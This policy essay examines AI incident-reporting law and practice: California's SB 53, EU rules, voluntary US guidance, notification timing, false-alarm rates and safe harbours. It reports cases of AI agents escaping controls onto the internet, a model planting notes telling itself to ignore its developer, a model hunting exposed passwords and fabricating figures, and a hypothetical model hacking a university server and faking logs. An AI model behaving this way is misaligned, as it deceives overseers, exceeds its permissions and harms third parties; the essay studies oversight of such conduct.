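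The state may still learn of a crossing through other parts of the law. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and tells the office about. Illinois also requires regular summaries, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

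These summaries come closest to a duty to notify a US authority about a dangerous model before its release. They are confidential, and California must limit access to staff who need it. But if a model crossed a threshold the day after a company sent its summary, the state might not hear about it for three months. The rule also depends on the company having made an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a duty to report them gives companies a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones. They also criticise restrictions in some states on sharing what the assessments reveal, since a federal agency may need information held by an office in Illinois.

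California also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new model. This requirement covers models that have crossed a threshold but, like the EU's rule, leaves a gap in reporting before release, and the government gets the information no sooner than the public.

A large developer can create a stronger duty for itself by promising in its safety framework to notify the government when a model reaches a capability threshold. SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so the attorney general could enforce that promise. But the company can also remove the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This gives companies a reason to promise less, much as the FTC's deception rule does.

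SB 53 also requires large developers to inform their directors of safety concerns, although this duty isn't tied to a particular threshold. Large developers must let employees who work on critical safety risks raise concerns anonymously about catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law. The company must share those concerns, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that anyone accused of wrongdoing doesn't receive the complaint about them.

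### California's plans to widen the definition

The 2026 incidents persuaded some former opponents of SB 53 that the law was too weak. OpenAI had opposed the bill, but by August it was asking California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

On 18 September, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave officials two months to recommend changes. Newsom asked them to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. SB 53 already provides for an annual review of which models and developers it covers, but not of how it defines an incident.

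The officials recommended expanding incident reporting, according to the governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also proposed independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This would allow California to act on an urgent report. At present the Office of Emergency Services can review a report and pass it on, but SB 53 doesn't let it order a developer to stop. The recommendations are not law, and expanding the definition of an incident to include loss of control wouldn't by itself cover a model like Astra, which reached a threshold without escaping.

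Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) support wider reporting in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53. They describe the law as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too quickly for legislators to be confident about stricter rules. They say California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In the law's first summer, the government did not receive enough information about the most important ones.

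### From a federal duty to federal requests

The United States briefly had a federal rule that could have alerted the government when a model crossed a capability red line. In October 2023, President Biden imposed reporting duties on developers of the largest models under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in tests for dangerous capabilities. They had to share the test results even if the model had harmed no one.

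In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect this information every quarter. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

Trump's own order of June 2026 asked only for voluntary access to models before release, so a developer can decline to take part.

The administration's tone changed in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted real visa applications. On 9 October the president's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Days later, at its first formal meeting, the force put Emil Michael in charge of designing a process for doing so, Hoefer reports. Michael is the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, and his department may want the capabilities of the models involved.

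The day after that meeting, three agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents. They were NIST, the NSA and CISA. Their guidance defines two terms:

- A **control incident** occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and so defeats the limits its operator placed on the task or the measures that keep it under human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
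- A **near miss** falls short of that but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

The definition doesn't require injury, deception or a billion dollars in damage. The Hugging Face hack would easily fit it, because the agents defeated the controls meant to keep them off the internet. An attack that someone directs, such as by hiding instructions in a web page that an agent reads, would not normally count as a control incident. A jailbreak by a human user is different from both, though the task force's broader process is meant to include it.

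The agencies also ask companies to keep logs that are hard to alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. They set up channels for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. A company that followed this advice would tell the government far more than California requires, but even this guidance doesn't clearly cover a model like Astra. A test result showing that a model could carry out an attack isn't an uninstructed action, and it is hard to call it a near miss if the model did nothing outside the test.

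None of these 2026 measures legally requires developers to report anything. The White House Accord is voluntary, and the three agencies call their practices voluntary too. The task force uses the word "must," but no reporting statute backs it.

Companies may obey the task force's requests anyway. Its leaders include the chairman of the FTC, which was already investigating several developers. The federal government is also a major customer, and The American Bazaar reports that the White House had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A company might reasonably worry about what would happen if it ignored a request from the same officials. But this pressure depends on who is in office and whom they choose to punish, and it doesn't give companies a settled definition or deadline to follow.

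### Should federal rules replace the state laws?

Congress has considered blocking state AI laws without agreeing on a replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. Supporters failed to attach similar language to the annual defence bill later that year. In December 2025 Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for legislation to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and by late November 2026 Congress had not passed a federal reporting law to replace the state laws.

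The main argument for a single federal rule is that developers operate nationally. Once all three laws are in force, a company may have to report one incident to four state offices under two deadlines. Wiley's lawyers say New York's law adds another unique state standard. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce argued for a national policy when they opposed SB 53 in 2025. Federal agencies also have more expertise in national security. Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger state laws, accept that states often lack the resources and political legitimacy to handle national security risks.

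Anthropic also preferred federal rules but supported SB 53, saying that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". This is the best reason to keep the state laws for now. If Congress overrode them without creating its own reporting duty, it would remove the country's only binding incident-reporting rules written for frontier AI. Newsom's office argued more broadly in *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) that Trump's order threatened state laws that protect the public, including children and older people. State laws also let other governments see what works, and Singer and colleagues expect California's experience to provide evidence for federal policy.

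Conflicting rules are less of a burden in incident reporting than in many other subjects. The three states use the same definition, so a company that meets the shortest deadline could send much the same report to each office. California also lets its Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if the federal reporting standards are at least roughly as strict. A company that chose to follow the federal standards would not have to report to California as well. New York's new office will also be able to approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk.

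California allows a federal guidance document to qualify as a substitute for SB 53 even if it isn't binding, but a company that chooses to follow the document instead breaks state law if it then fails to do so. The October guidance could therefore become enforceable in California for companies that opt in. The state would first have to decide that voluntary channels amount to a reporting standard as strict as its own, which seems doubtful without a firm deadline.

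SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. California might never receive a report of an incident, even a fatal one, if a military contract forbade the company to tell anyone else about it.

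## Who should be told first, how soon and how much?

When a model reaches a capability threshold without hurting anyone, its developer faces few legal deadlines and mostly decides for itself whom to tell first, how long to wait and how much detail to give. The law sets deadlines for some harmful incidents, but the shortest is 24 hours. An organisation with someone else's AI agent on its network needs a phone call much sooner than that.

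### Board first, everyone at once, or outsiders first

If a company tells its board first, it contacts outsiders only after the directors have decided what to do. The directors can stop a training run the same day, and outsiders later hear one consistent account. If the test result that prompted the report was a mistake, nobody outside the company has acted on it. But the directors may take a long time to decide. They may need days to meet, and if a product launch is approaching, they can always ask for another week of analysis. By then it may be too late for an outside tester to influence the decision.

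The US government has a system for warning the president and other senior officials simultaneously. Agencies have used the Critical Information Communications system, known as CRITIC, to send urgent warnings since 1959. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends it as a model for a government-run AI project. In CRITIC's first year, the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. As of 1979, any government official could write a warning, but only the NSA could transmit it. An automated system then delivered it to every recipient at the same time and overrode less urgent messages.

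If everyone receives a warning at once, no recipient can soften it or withhold it from the others. But CRITIC's recipients all work for one government, whereas a company's directors, a European regulator and an American health agency have different interests and secrecy rules. If the company alerts all three within an hour of a test result, it will have to answer three sets of questions while its few experts are still checking the result.

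When harm is imminent, a company should notify outsiders before its board. If an AI agent is inside a hospital's network, only the hospital can disconnect its machines, so it shouldn't have to wait an hour while the company gathers its directors. A junior employee could, however, misjudge the danger and cause a panic.

Other industries accept that risk. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops the line. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something similar for AI: any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by alerting a single contact on duty. The employee would then have to justify the halt to the internal compliance and risk teams within the hour. If the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior government official would be told within several more hours. A longer pause would need more senior approval. The contact on duty would not interact with the model,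 in case it had learned to manipulate people.

A private company can adapt this by having its board approve emergency calls in advance. The directors might agree that if a model is active on someone else's system, or a life is in danger, the officer on duty should call the affected organisation immediately and tell the board afterwards.

If a model crosses a capability threshold but no harm has occurred, the company can reasonably tell the board a few hours before it tells outside testers, provided that head start has a fixed limit. After that, the company should contact the testers whether or not the directors have met. Otherwise the board can veto the notice, and the public depends on directors who may prefer not to use their other powers.

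### Why an early alarm is often false

A company that gives notice after the first worrying test will often be wrong, even if the test is good. Suppose developers test 1,000 models, of which 5% have crossed a red line. A test that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 45 models correctly and 95 wrongly. These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to establish because nobody knows for certain which models have crossed.

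| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly crossed the line | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Did not cross it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about 32%, are real. Models below the line outnumber those above it by 19 to one, so a modest error rate among them produces more false alarms than real ones.

A result with no alarm is much more informative, because only five of the 860 models that pass without an alarm (about 0.6%) have crossed the line. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a similar distinction. Some of the company's evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. To find out, the company also considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out the capability and expensive third-party tests. It treats any single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower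 bound, because better tools and techniques may bring out more later.

A confirmation test helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first test. Suppose the 140 flagged models take a second test that is just as accurate. It will flag about 40 of the 45 that crossed the line and about 10 of the 95 that did not, so roughly 81% of the confirmed alarms are real. But it will also miss four or five models that did cross. If both tests use the same questions, and a model saw the answers in training, the second test will repeat the first one's mistake.

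Whether a company should tell anyone before the second test depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. There are about 2.1 false alarms for every real one here, so a preliminary notice is worth sending if the benefit of an early warning about a real crossing is more than 2.1 times the harm of a false one. An outside testing body might lose a few days' work to a false alarm, which is a small loss compared with missing a model that helps people make a pathogen. A public announcement can frighten people and draw attackers' attention to the capability, and the company can't take it back. A company should therefore tell testers early and usually wait for confirmation before telling the public.

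A company should label a preliminary notice as preliminary and state which test raised the alarm, what is known about the test's error rate and when to expect a second result. If the alarm proves false, the company should send a correction to everyone who received the notice. Officials who learn that two of three urgent warnings were wrong may ignore the fourth, unless the company told them from the start to expect errors.

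### Setting a warning threshold

A company can gain time to confirm its findings by setting a warning threshold below the red line. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would trigger a pause. In *Towards AI-45° Law*, a 2024 paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Yang, Lu and colleagues call the lower limit a "yellow line". Models would need only basic tests until they crossed it, and more rigorous checks after that.

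The warning threshold also makes alarms about the red line more reliable. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 models have passed a warning threshold, including all 50 that have crossed the red line. If developers run the red-line test only on those 200, they still get 45 real alarms but only 15 false ones, so 75% of the alarms are real. This assumes developers can identify the 200 correctly. The true figure would probably be lower, because models close to the red line are harder to classify.

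The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two kinds of threshold that the Forum's members use in sequence. A model reaches an "enabling capability threshold" when it gains an ability that could make extreme harm possible, and the company then assesses it more deeply. The company applies a separate standard to decide whether it can safely release the model or train it further with safeguards in place. A notice should make clear whether the model has only reached the first threshold or has also failed the second, because a model that has reached the first may be safe with its safeguards, while one that fails the second is too dangerous for the use the company had planned.

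### What each recipient needs

The same event calls for different notices, because recipients have different jobs.

| Recipient | What the notice should contain |
|---|---|
| Board | The decision required, the deadline for making it, the options and their costs, and any disagreement among staff |
| Testing body | The test methods, the full results, and access to the model, including a version that does not refuse dangerous requests |
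| Defending agencies | What the model enables people to do, the likely targets, and how soon others may have the same capability |
| Public | What people can do to protect themselves, such as installing an update, and which products are affected |

A board notice has to make clear what the directors are supposed to decide, and a long description of the test doesn't do that. It should include at least three options, such as continuing, continuing with restricted access and pausing, along with what managers will do if the board doesn't answer in time.

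Defending agencies need to be told early, even if they get less technical detail than the testers. Once they know what kind of system is at risk, they can start using the temporary head start that OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls a "defender's window".

The amount of detail should also depend on the danger. Signatories of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept that the detail in their reporting should be proportionate to the systemic risk. A one-page report might be enough for a model just past a warning threshold, while a model that may have crossed a red line might need a full technical annex.

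Methods that would help an attacker should go to very few people. In a biological case, these include the prompts that got past the model's refusals and the laboratory steps where its advice made the most difference. Each extra reader might leak them, and a leak can't be undone. Most of the people and agencies notified don't need them. A health agency deciding which treatments to stockpile needs to know what type of pathogen is involved, but not how the model would help someone make it. The testers who have to repeat the result and the engineers who have to fix the safeguards do need the methods.

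Software flaws need somewhat different treatment, because the owner can't repair a flaw without knowing exactly what it is. Publication can also become the safer course, because users can then switch the software off or protect themselves in some other way. No comparable step would make it safe to publish a method for producing a pathogen. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* says the company may publish a flaw in another organisation's software in circumstances that include when the software's maker gives permission, when there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, and when the maker doesn't respond.

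Withholding details can also hide a weak argument. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, recommend that companies explain what they have left out and why, because otherwise a regulator can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. They also want companies to include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions. When deciding what to redact, they add, companies should consider that a misbehaving AI system might read the report.

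### A biological threshold, hour by hour

A hypothetical case shows how little of this the law requires. A large American developer is testing an unreleased model. The company is subject to California's SB 53, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has already told the European Commission how large the model is. Its safety framework requires staff to report any test result above a set score to an internal safety committee. As OpenAI and Anthropic have done, the company treats a threshold as crossed if it can't rule that out, and managers then promptly tell the board.

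At 9 a.m. on a Monday, a test suggests that an AI company's model could give people with basic scientific training real help in making a known pathogen. Nobody has misused the model, and nothing suggests that it has acted outside the test.

| Time | Who tells whom | Contents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Test staff tell the safety committee | The score, the test and its known weaknesses | Company policy |
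| Monday, 10 a.m. | The committee tells the chief executive and head of security | A request to restrict access and pause further training | Advisable |
| Monday, noon | The chief executive tells the director who chairs the board's risk committee | A preliminary notice, with the decisions the board may face on Tuesday | Advisable |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | The company tells a government AI safety institute | The methods, access to the model and a request for an independent test | Advisable |
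| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Managers tell the full board that a second in-house test, with new questions, could not rule out a crossing | The options, their costs and a recommendation | Company policy |
| Tuesday, 1 p.m. | The company tells the government's health and security agencies | The capability, the type of pathogen and the planned release date, but no methods | Advisable |
| The following Monday | The company updates everyone it has told | The institute's result, with a correction if the alarm was false | Advisable |
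| Within about three months | The company tells California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Law |
| By release | The company tells the EU AI Office and publishes a summary in California | The risk assessment and the safeguards | Law |

No law requires a notice in the first week. The two notices that company policy requires have some legal force, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But companies would be notifying the safety institute and the health agencies voluntarily, and those are the notices that would allow an outside check and give defenders time to prepare.

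The director who chairs the risk committee hears three hours before the institute does and could object in that time, but the company notifies the institute at 3 p.m. regardless. The company tells the health and security agencies only after its second in-house test, because a false alarm would do them more harm than it would do the institute. It doesn't wait for the institute's own result, which could take a week. The public hears nothing during that week because there is nothing useful people at home could do.

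"The board" may also mean more than one group of directors. OpenAI, for instance, makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk under EU rules. A company should decide in advance which directors to call.

### The same case with a break-in

In a variation on this case, the company's logs at 9 a.m. on Monday also show that the model got onto the internet during the test and entered a server at a European university.

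The company should call the university within minutes, before telling any other outsider, while engineers shut the model down. The university needs to know when the model entered, which accounts and addresses it used, which files it touched, what it may have left behind and whom to call with questions. It doesn't need the results of the biological test unless the server held something relevant, such as pathogen data. The company should tell the board at the same time, but doesn't need its approval to make the call. SB 53 and the EU Code direct incident reports to public authorities, so they don't require the call to the university, though it is advisable.

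The company also has much less reason to wait for confirmation. Errors in a capability test may take a week to discover, but the university can compare the company's logs with its own that morning. The first notice should leave open why the model broke in, because that is harder to establish. Anthropic, for example, had to retract its first explanation of its own models' break-ins.

The legal position changes too, though by less than one might expect:

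- **California.** Of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident, the likeliest to apply is deception of the developer. If the model faked its logs to hide the break-in, the biological result strengthens the case for reporting, since a deceptive agent that can also help to make a pathogen is more dangerous than one that can't. The company would then have 15 days to report, and only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if anyone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
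- **The EU.** The Code gives the company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The company might argue that the rule does not apply to a model that has never been on sale, but it would be unwise to spend those five days arguing.
- **The US government.** The break-in would count as a control incident, but neither the federal guidance nor the task force's demand for immediate disclosure is binding, so this notice is advisable.

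The result would be different if the model had only posted messages on the university's public website, although the university would still want to know about them. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they used a German-language wiki as a message board. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, reports that the Code sets no deadline for that kind of event.

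The health and security agencies should now be told on Monday morning instead of Tuesday afternoon. They need to know about the capability and whether the model could have copied itself or sent biological information to anyone. The public should be told once the university has secured its server, or earlier if other organisations need to check theirs.

### OpenAI's disclosure targets

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced its own timetable for telling the public about model misbehaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee can flag a suspected case for the company's safety and alignment teams to review. The teams then put it on one of three tracks:

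| Track | Target for public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally a complex case involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal duties and obligations to other organisations can delay the details. The company says it favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain. An employee who wants to disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

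The targets are voluntary, and they filled a gap. A week earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that the White House's unpublished testing framework included no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models.

OpenAI published six reports alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own summaries telling itself to ignore messages from its developer, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched public code for exposed passwords to online services, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. The earliest incident dated from the previous October, about eleven months before the public heard of it. A target of six business days does little to shorten such a delay if most of it passes before anyone flags the case.

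The main weakness is that cases involving third parties generally go on the slowest track. The targets cover only public disclosure, which can rightly come later in these cases because the other organisation may need time to repair its systems. But that organisation needs a private warning sooner than anyone. For the Medicare breach, which was not among the six reports, a limit of 12 business days from OpenAI's internal record of 12 August would have expired on 28 August, almost two weeks before the company wrote to Australia.

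### The IAPS standard for internal use

Five months earlier, Delaney and colleagues at IAPS had proposed a timetable for telling regulators about models that a company uses internally. They wanted companies to be able to write one report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU, instead of three different ones. A developer would ask three questions:

1. Does the system pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have gone through a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If not, the developer has nothing to add to its routine reports.
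2. Has something undermined the previous safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough to use? If so, or if no safety case exists yet, the developer sends regulators a new or updated one within 14 days. A serious and unforeseen incident also calls for a new safety case.
3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the developer sends another, even if little has changed.

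The safety case covers whether the model can cause harm (means), whether it is inclined to (motive), and whether the company's controls would let it (opportunity). It also assesses the means, motive and opportunity of employees who might misuse the model. Regulators would receive the material on employees in a confidential annex, because details of a company's defences could help a malicious insider. The public would get a summary with sensitive passages removed.

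Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. If the 14-day limit had run from 24 February, regulators would have had a safety case by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement.

OpenAI's targets and the IAPS standard cover different events. In the invented biological case, the model reached a dangerous capability without misbehaving, so OpenAI's targets would not clearly apply. Under the IAPS standard, regulators would receive a new safety case within two weeks. After the break-in, both would apply. The university would still need a separate phone call, because OpenAI's targets are for telling the public and the IAPS proposal covers periodic risk reports, leaving incident reports to other rules.

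Fourteen days is a reasonable time to write a careful safety case, but too long to wait for a first warning. A company could send a one-page preliminary notice within a day and the full safety case within the 14 days.

Under both timetables, the company makes the first judgement. OpenAI's staff decide which track an incident belongs on, and under the IAPS standard the developer decides whether its safety case still holds. An executive who doesn't want to report can avoid either deadline by concluding that nothing important has changed.

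## What makes a company report honestly?

An executive who learns of an alarming test result or a break-in may weigh the consequences of reporting it against the chance that someone else will find out. A candid report sets out what failed, when staff discovered it and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use those facts to establish what the company knew and when. Customers may also leave, and officials may demand changes that delay the next model. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their 2026 incidents and both later received subpoenas from the FTC, although its investigation had begun before either account came out.

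A company has little to lose by staying silent if nobody finds out. Even if someone does, the company may not be prosecuted. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without authorisation, and when an AI agent acts by itself, there may be no such person. Victims might still sue for negligence, but only if they learn whose agent it was.

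Suppose a candid report would cost a company $20 million in legal fees, delays and lost sales. Silence would cost it $50 million if someone else exposed the incident and nothing otherwise. Silence is therefore cheaper on average when the chance of exposure is below 40% ($20 million divided by $50 million). The table shows how that threshold would change with a fine or with a safe harbour, which limits how a company's own report can be used against it. All the amounts are invented.

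| Change | Chance of exposure above which reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| $1 million fine for silence | 39% |
| $150 million fine for silence | 10% |
| Safe harbour that halves the cost of reporting | 20% |

A $1 million fine, California's maximum for one violation, hardly matters here. Whistleblowers and outside detection instead raise the chance of exposure. Real executives don't have such exact numbers. Some would report out of conscience, but a good rule shouldn't depend on that.

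### Deciding that nothing happened

A company can avoid reporting by concluding that no line was crossed. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained, without prompting, that definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report too much if they fear being punished for not reporting, or to hold back a report if they are unsure whether legal protections cover it.

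A safety framework might draw the line at "significant" help to novices. In a hypothetical trial, eight of 20 novices complete a laboratory task with the model's help, and four of 20 complete it without. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but in groups this small the difference is not statistically significant, so the company can truthfully write that it found no significant effect. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the difference would easily be significant. The company chooses the size of the trial, how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and what "significant" means.

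It helps if a company must treat the line as crossed unless it can show otherwise, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. The company then can't use the small trial to show that the line wasn't crossed, because the result can't rule out a large effect. A law could also require companies to record each decision not to report, and let an auditor read those records.

### What experts think of red lines

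For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to discuss AI that automates AI research. In August and September 2025, they interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

The researchers were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea. One employee of a frontier company said verifying that everyone was complying would be "a nightmare". Another participant worried that lines set too early would hold back useful work and lines set too late would be useless. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. Their ideas included mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research.

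Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep these models internal, outsiders will depend even more on what companies choose to report. But the sample was small and not random, and the first author coded the interviews alone, with help from Claude for some categories, so the study is better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how many hold each view.

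Those who prefer transparency to red lines still need a trigger, because a company has to know what to report and when. Reports at fixed intervals come closest to solving this, since their due dates are set in advance.

An older survey found more support for thresholds. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce risk in four areas: critical sectors, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four areas.

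| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce risk |
|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports and security information | 70–91% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Thresholds set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

The experts were more confident in reporting than in halting. But the survey assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it, so the answers don't show whether the experts thought a company would halt voluntarily. Fewer than 8% of the experts worked in industry. Better evidence for doubting that companies would halt voluntarily is that several leading developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause by mid-2026.

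### GovAI's seven recommendations

In GovAI's September 2026 brief on incident reporting, Zaheed Kara argues that thorough investigations are essential for understanding why AI systems misbehave. Kara says current rules don't reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent people investigate them or that the industry learns from them. The brief's seven recommendations address these three weaknesses.

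| Weakness | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Incidents go unreported | 1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses. 2. Cover models during training, evaluation and internal use. 3. Pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. |
| Independent investigation is rare | 4. Require it for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. 5. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent was responsible. 6. Specify what data developers must preserve. |
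| Lessons go unused | 7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry. |

Kara's main example is the Hugging Face hack, which exposed gaps in both California's rules and the EU's.

Most of these proposals add duties, and only the safe harbour makes reporting less damaging for the company. That matters most for near misses. Outsiders rarely discover an escape attempt that a firewall stopped, so a company that hides one has close to zero chance of being caught, and even a large fine may not deter it from staying silent.

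### Safe harbour and the pilots' bargain

American aviation has offered a safe harbour for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain (NASA, 2021). The United crew told their company, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

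The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It then had NASA collect the reports, because pilots would be more open with an agency that could keep them anonymous. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), someone who breaks a flying rule and reports it can avoid a fine or a suspended licence on these conditions:

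- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still establish the violation from other evidence, but it waives the penalty. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and the FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

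According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, for a total of 2,068,784. Staff sent 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. After another, the FAA arranged to correct a chart that disagreed with the one controllers were using. These repairs are useful, but the totals don't prove that the system prevented crashes.

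Denmark offers stronger evidence that protecting people who report encourages candour. In 2001 it made reporting mandatory for air traffic controllers, promised not to punish those who reported, and made it an offence to fail to report or to breach a reporter's confidentiality. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

The comparison between pilots and AI companies is weakest on anonymity. A pilot is one of hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a report about an agent escaping a particular test could identify its developer even without a name. Pilots also report their own mistakes, while a company's report passes through lawyers and executives. The FAA can promise leniency because it is the authority that pilots fear most, but an AI developer has to think about the FTC, state attorneys general, the EU, shareholders and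 victims. One agency's promise would cover only part of that risk, and no safe harbour can stop customers from leaving.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that it may protect careless companies. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that few systems are meant both to teach safety and to hold companies accountable, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. They suggest a separate system for each. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, similarly proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. A sensible compromise for AI would be that a prompt and complete report could not be used to fine the company. Victims could still sue, and the company would lose the protection if it hid something.

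*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a bond as another incentive alongside a safe harbour. Developers would pay it before joining a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. The bond would have to be large to influence a frontier developer, and someone would have to judge what counts as good faith.

### Penalties for silence

Even victims of hacking often don't report it. The FBI had secret access to the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, for seven months from July 2022, so it could see whom the gang had attacked. FBI director Christopher Wray said only about 20% of the victims had reported the attack to law enforcement.

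Congress passed a law in 2022 that combines a penalty with a safe harbour. It gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Regulators generally can't punish a company on the basis of its report alone, and plaintiffs can't use the report in court. If a company stays silent, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, can subpoena the information and pass it to prosecutors and regulators. A company therefore gets better treatment if it reports before anyone asks. But the duty to report depends on detailed rules, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to finish them. The rules it proposed would apply to about 316,000 organisations.

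Older state laws make companies tell people when their personal data is stolen, and there is some evidence that these laws work. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), estimated that they reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average.

In cyber reporting, the victim reports the incident, whereas in AI reporting, the developer that caused the harm does. Legislators can protect a hospital that reports a hack without seeming to excuse the attacker, but protecting a developer whose agent hacked the hospital could look like excusing the harm. The hospital also has its own reasons to look for intruders, but a developer that faces a penalty only for hiding what it knows may prefer not to find out what its agents have done.

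### Too many reports, and too little searching

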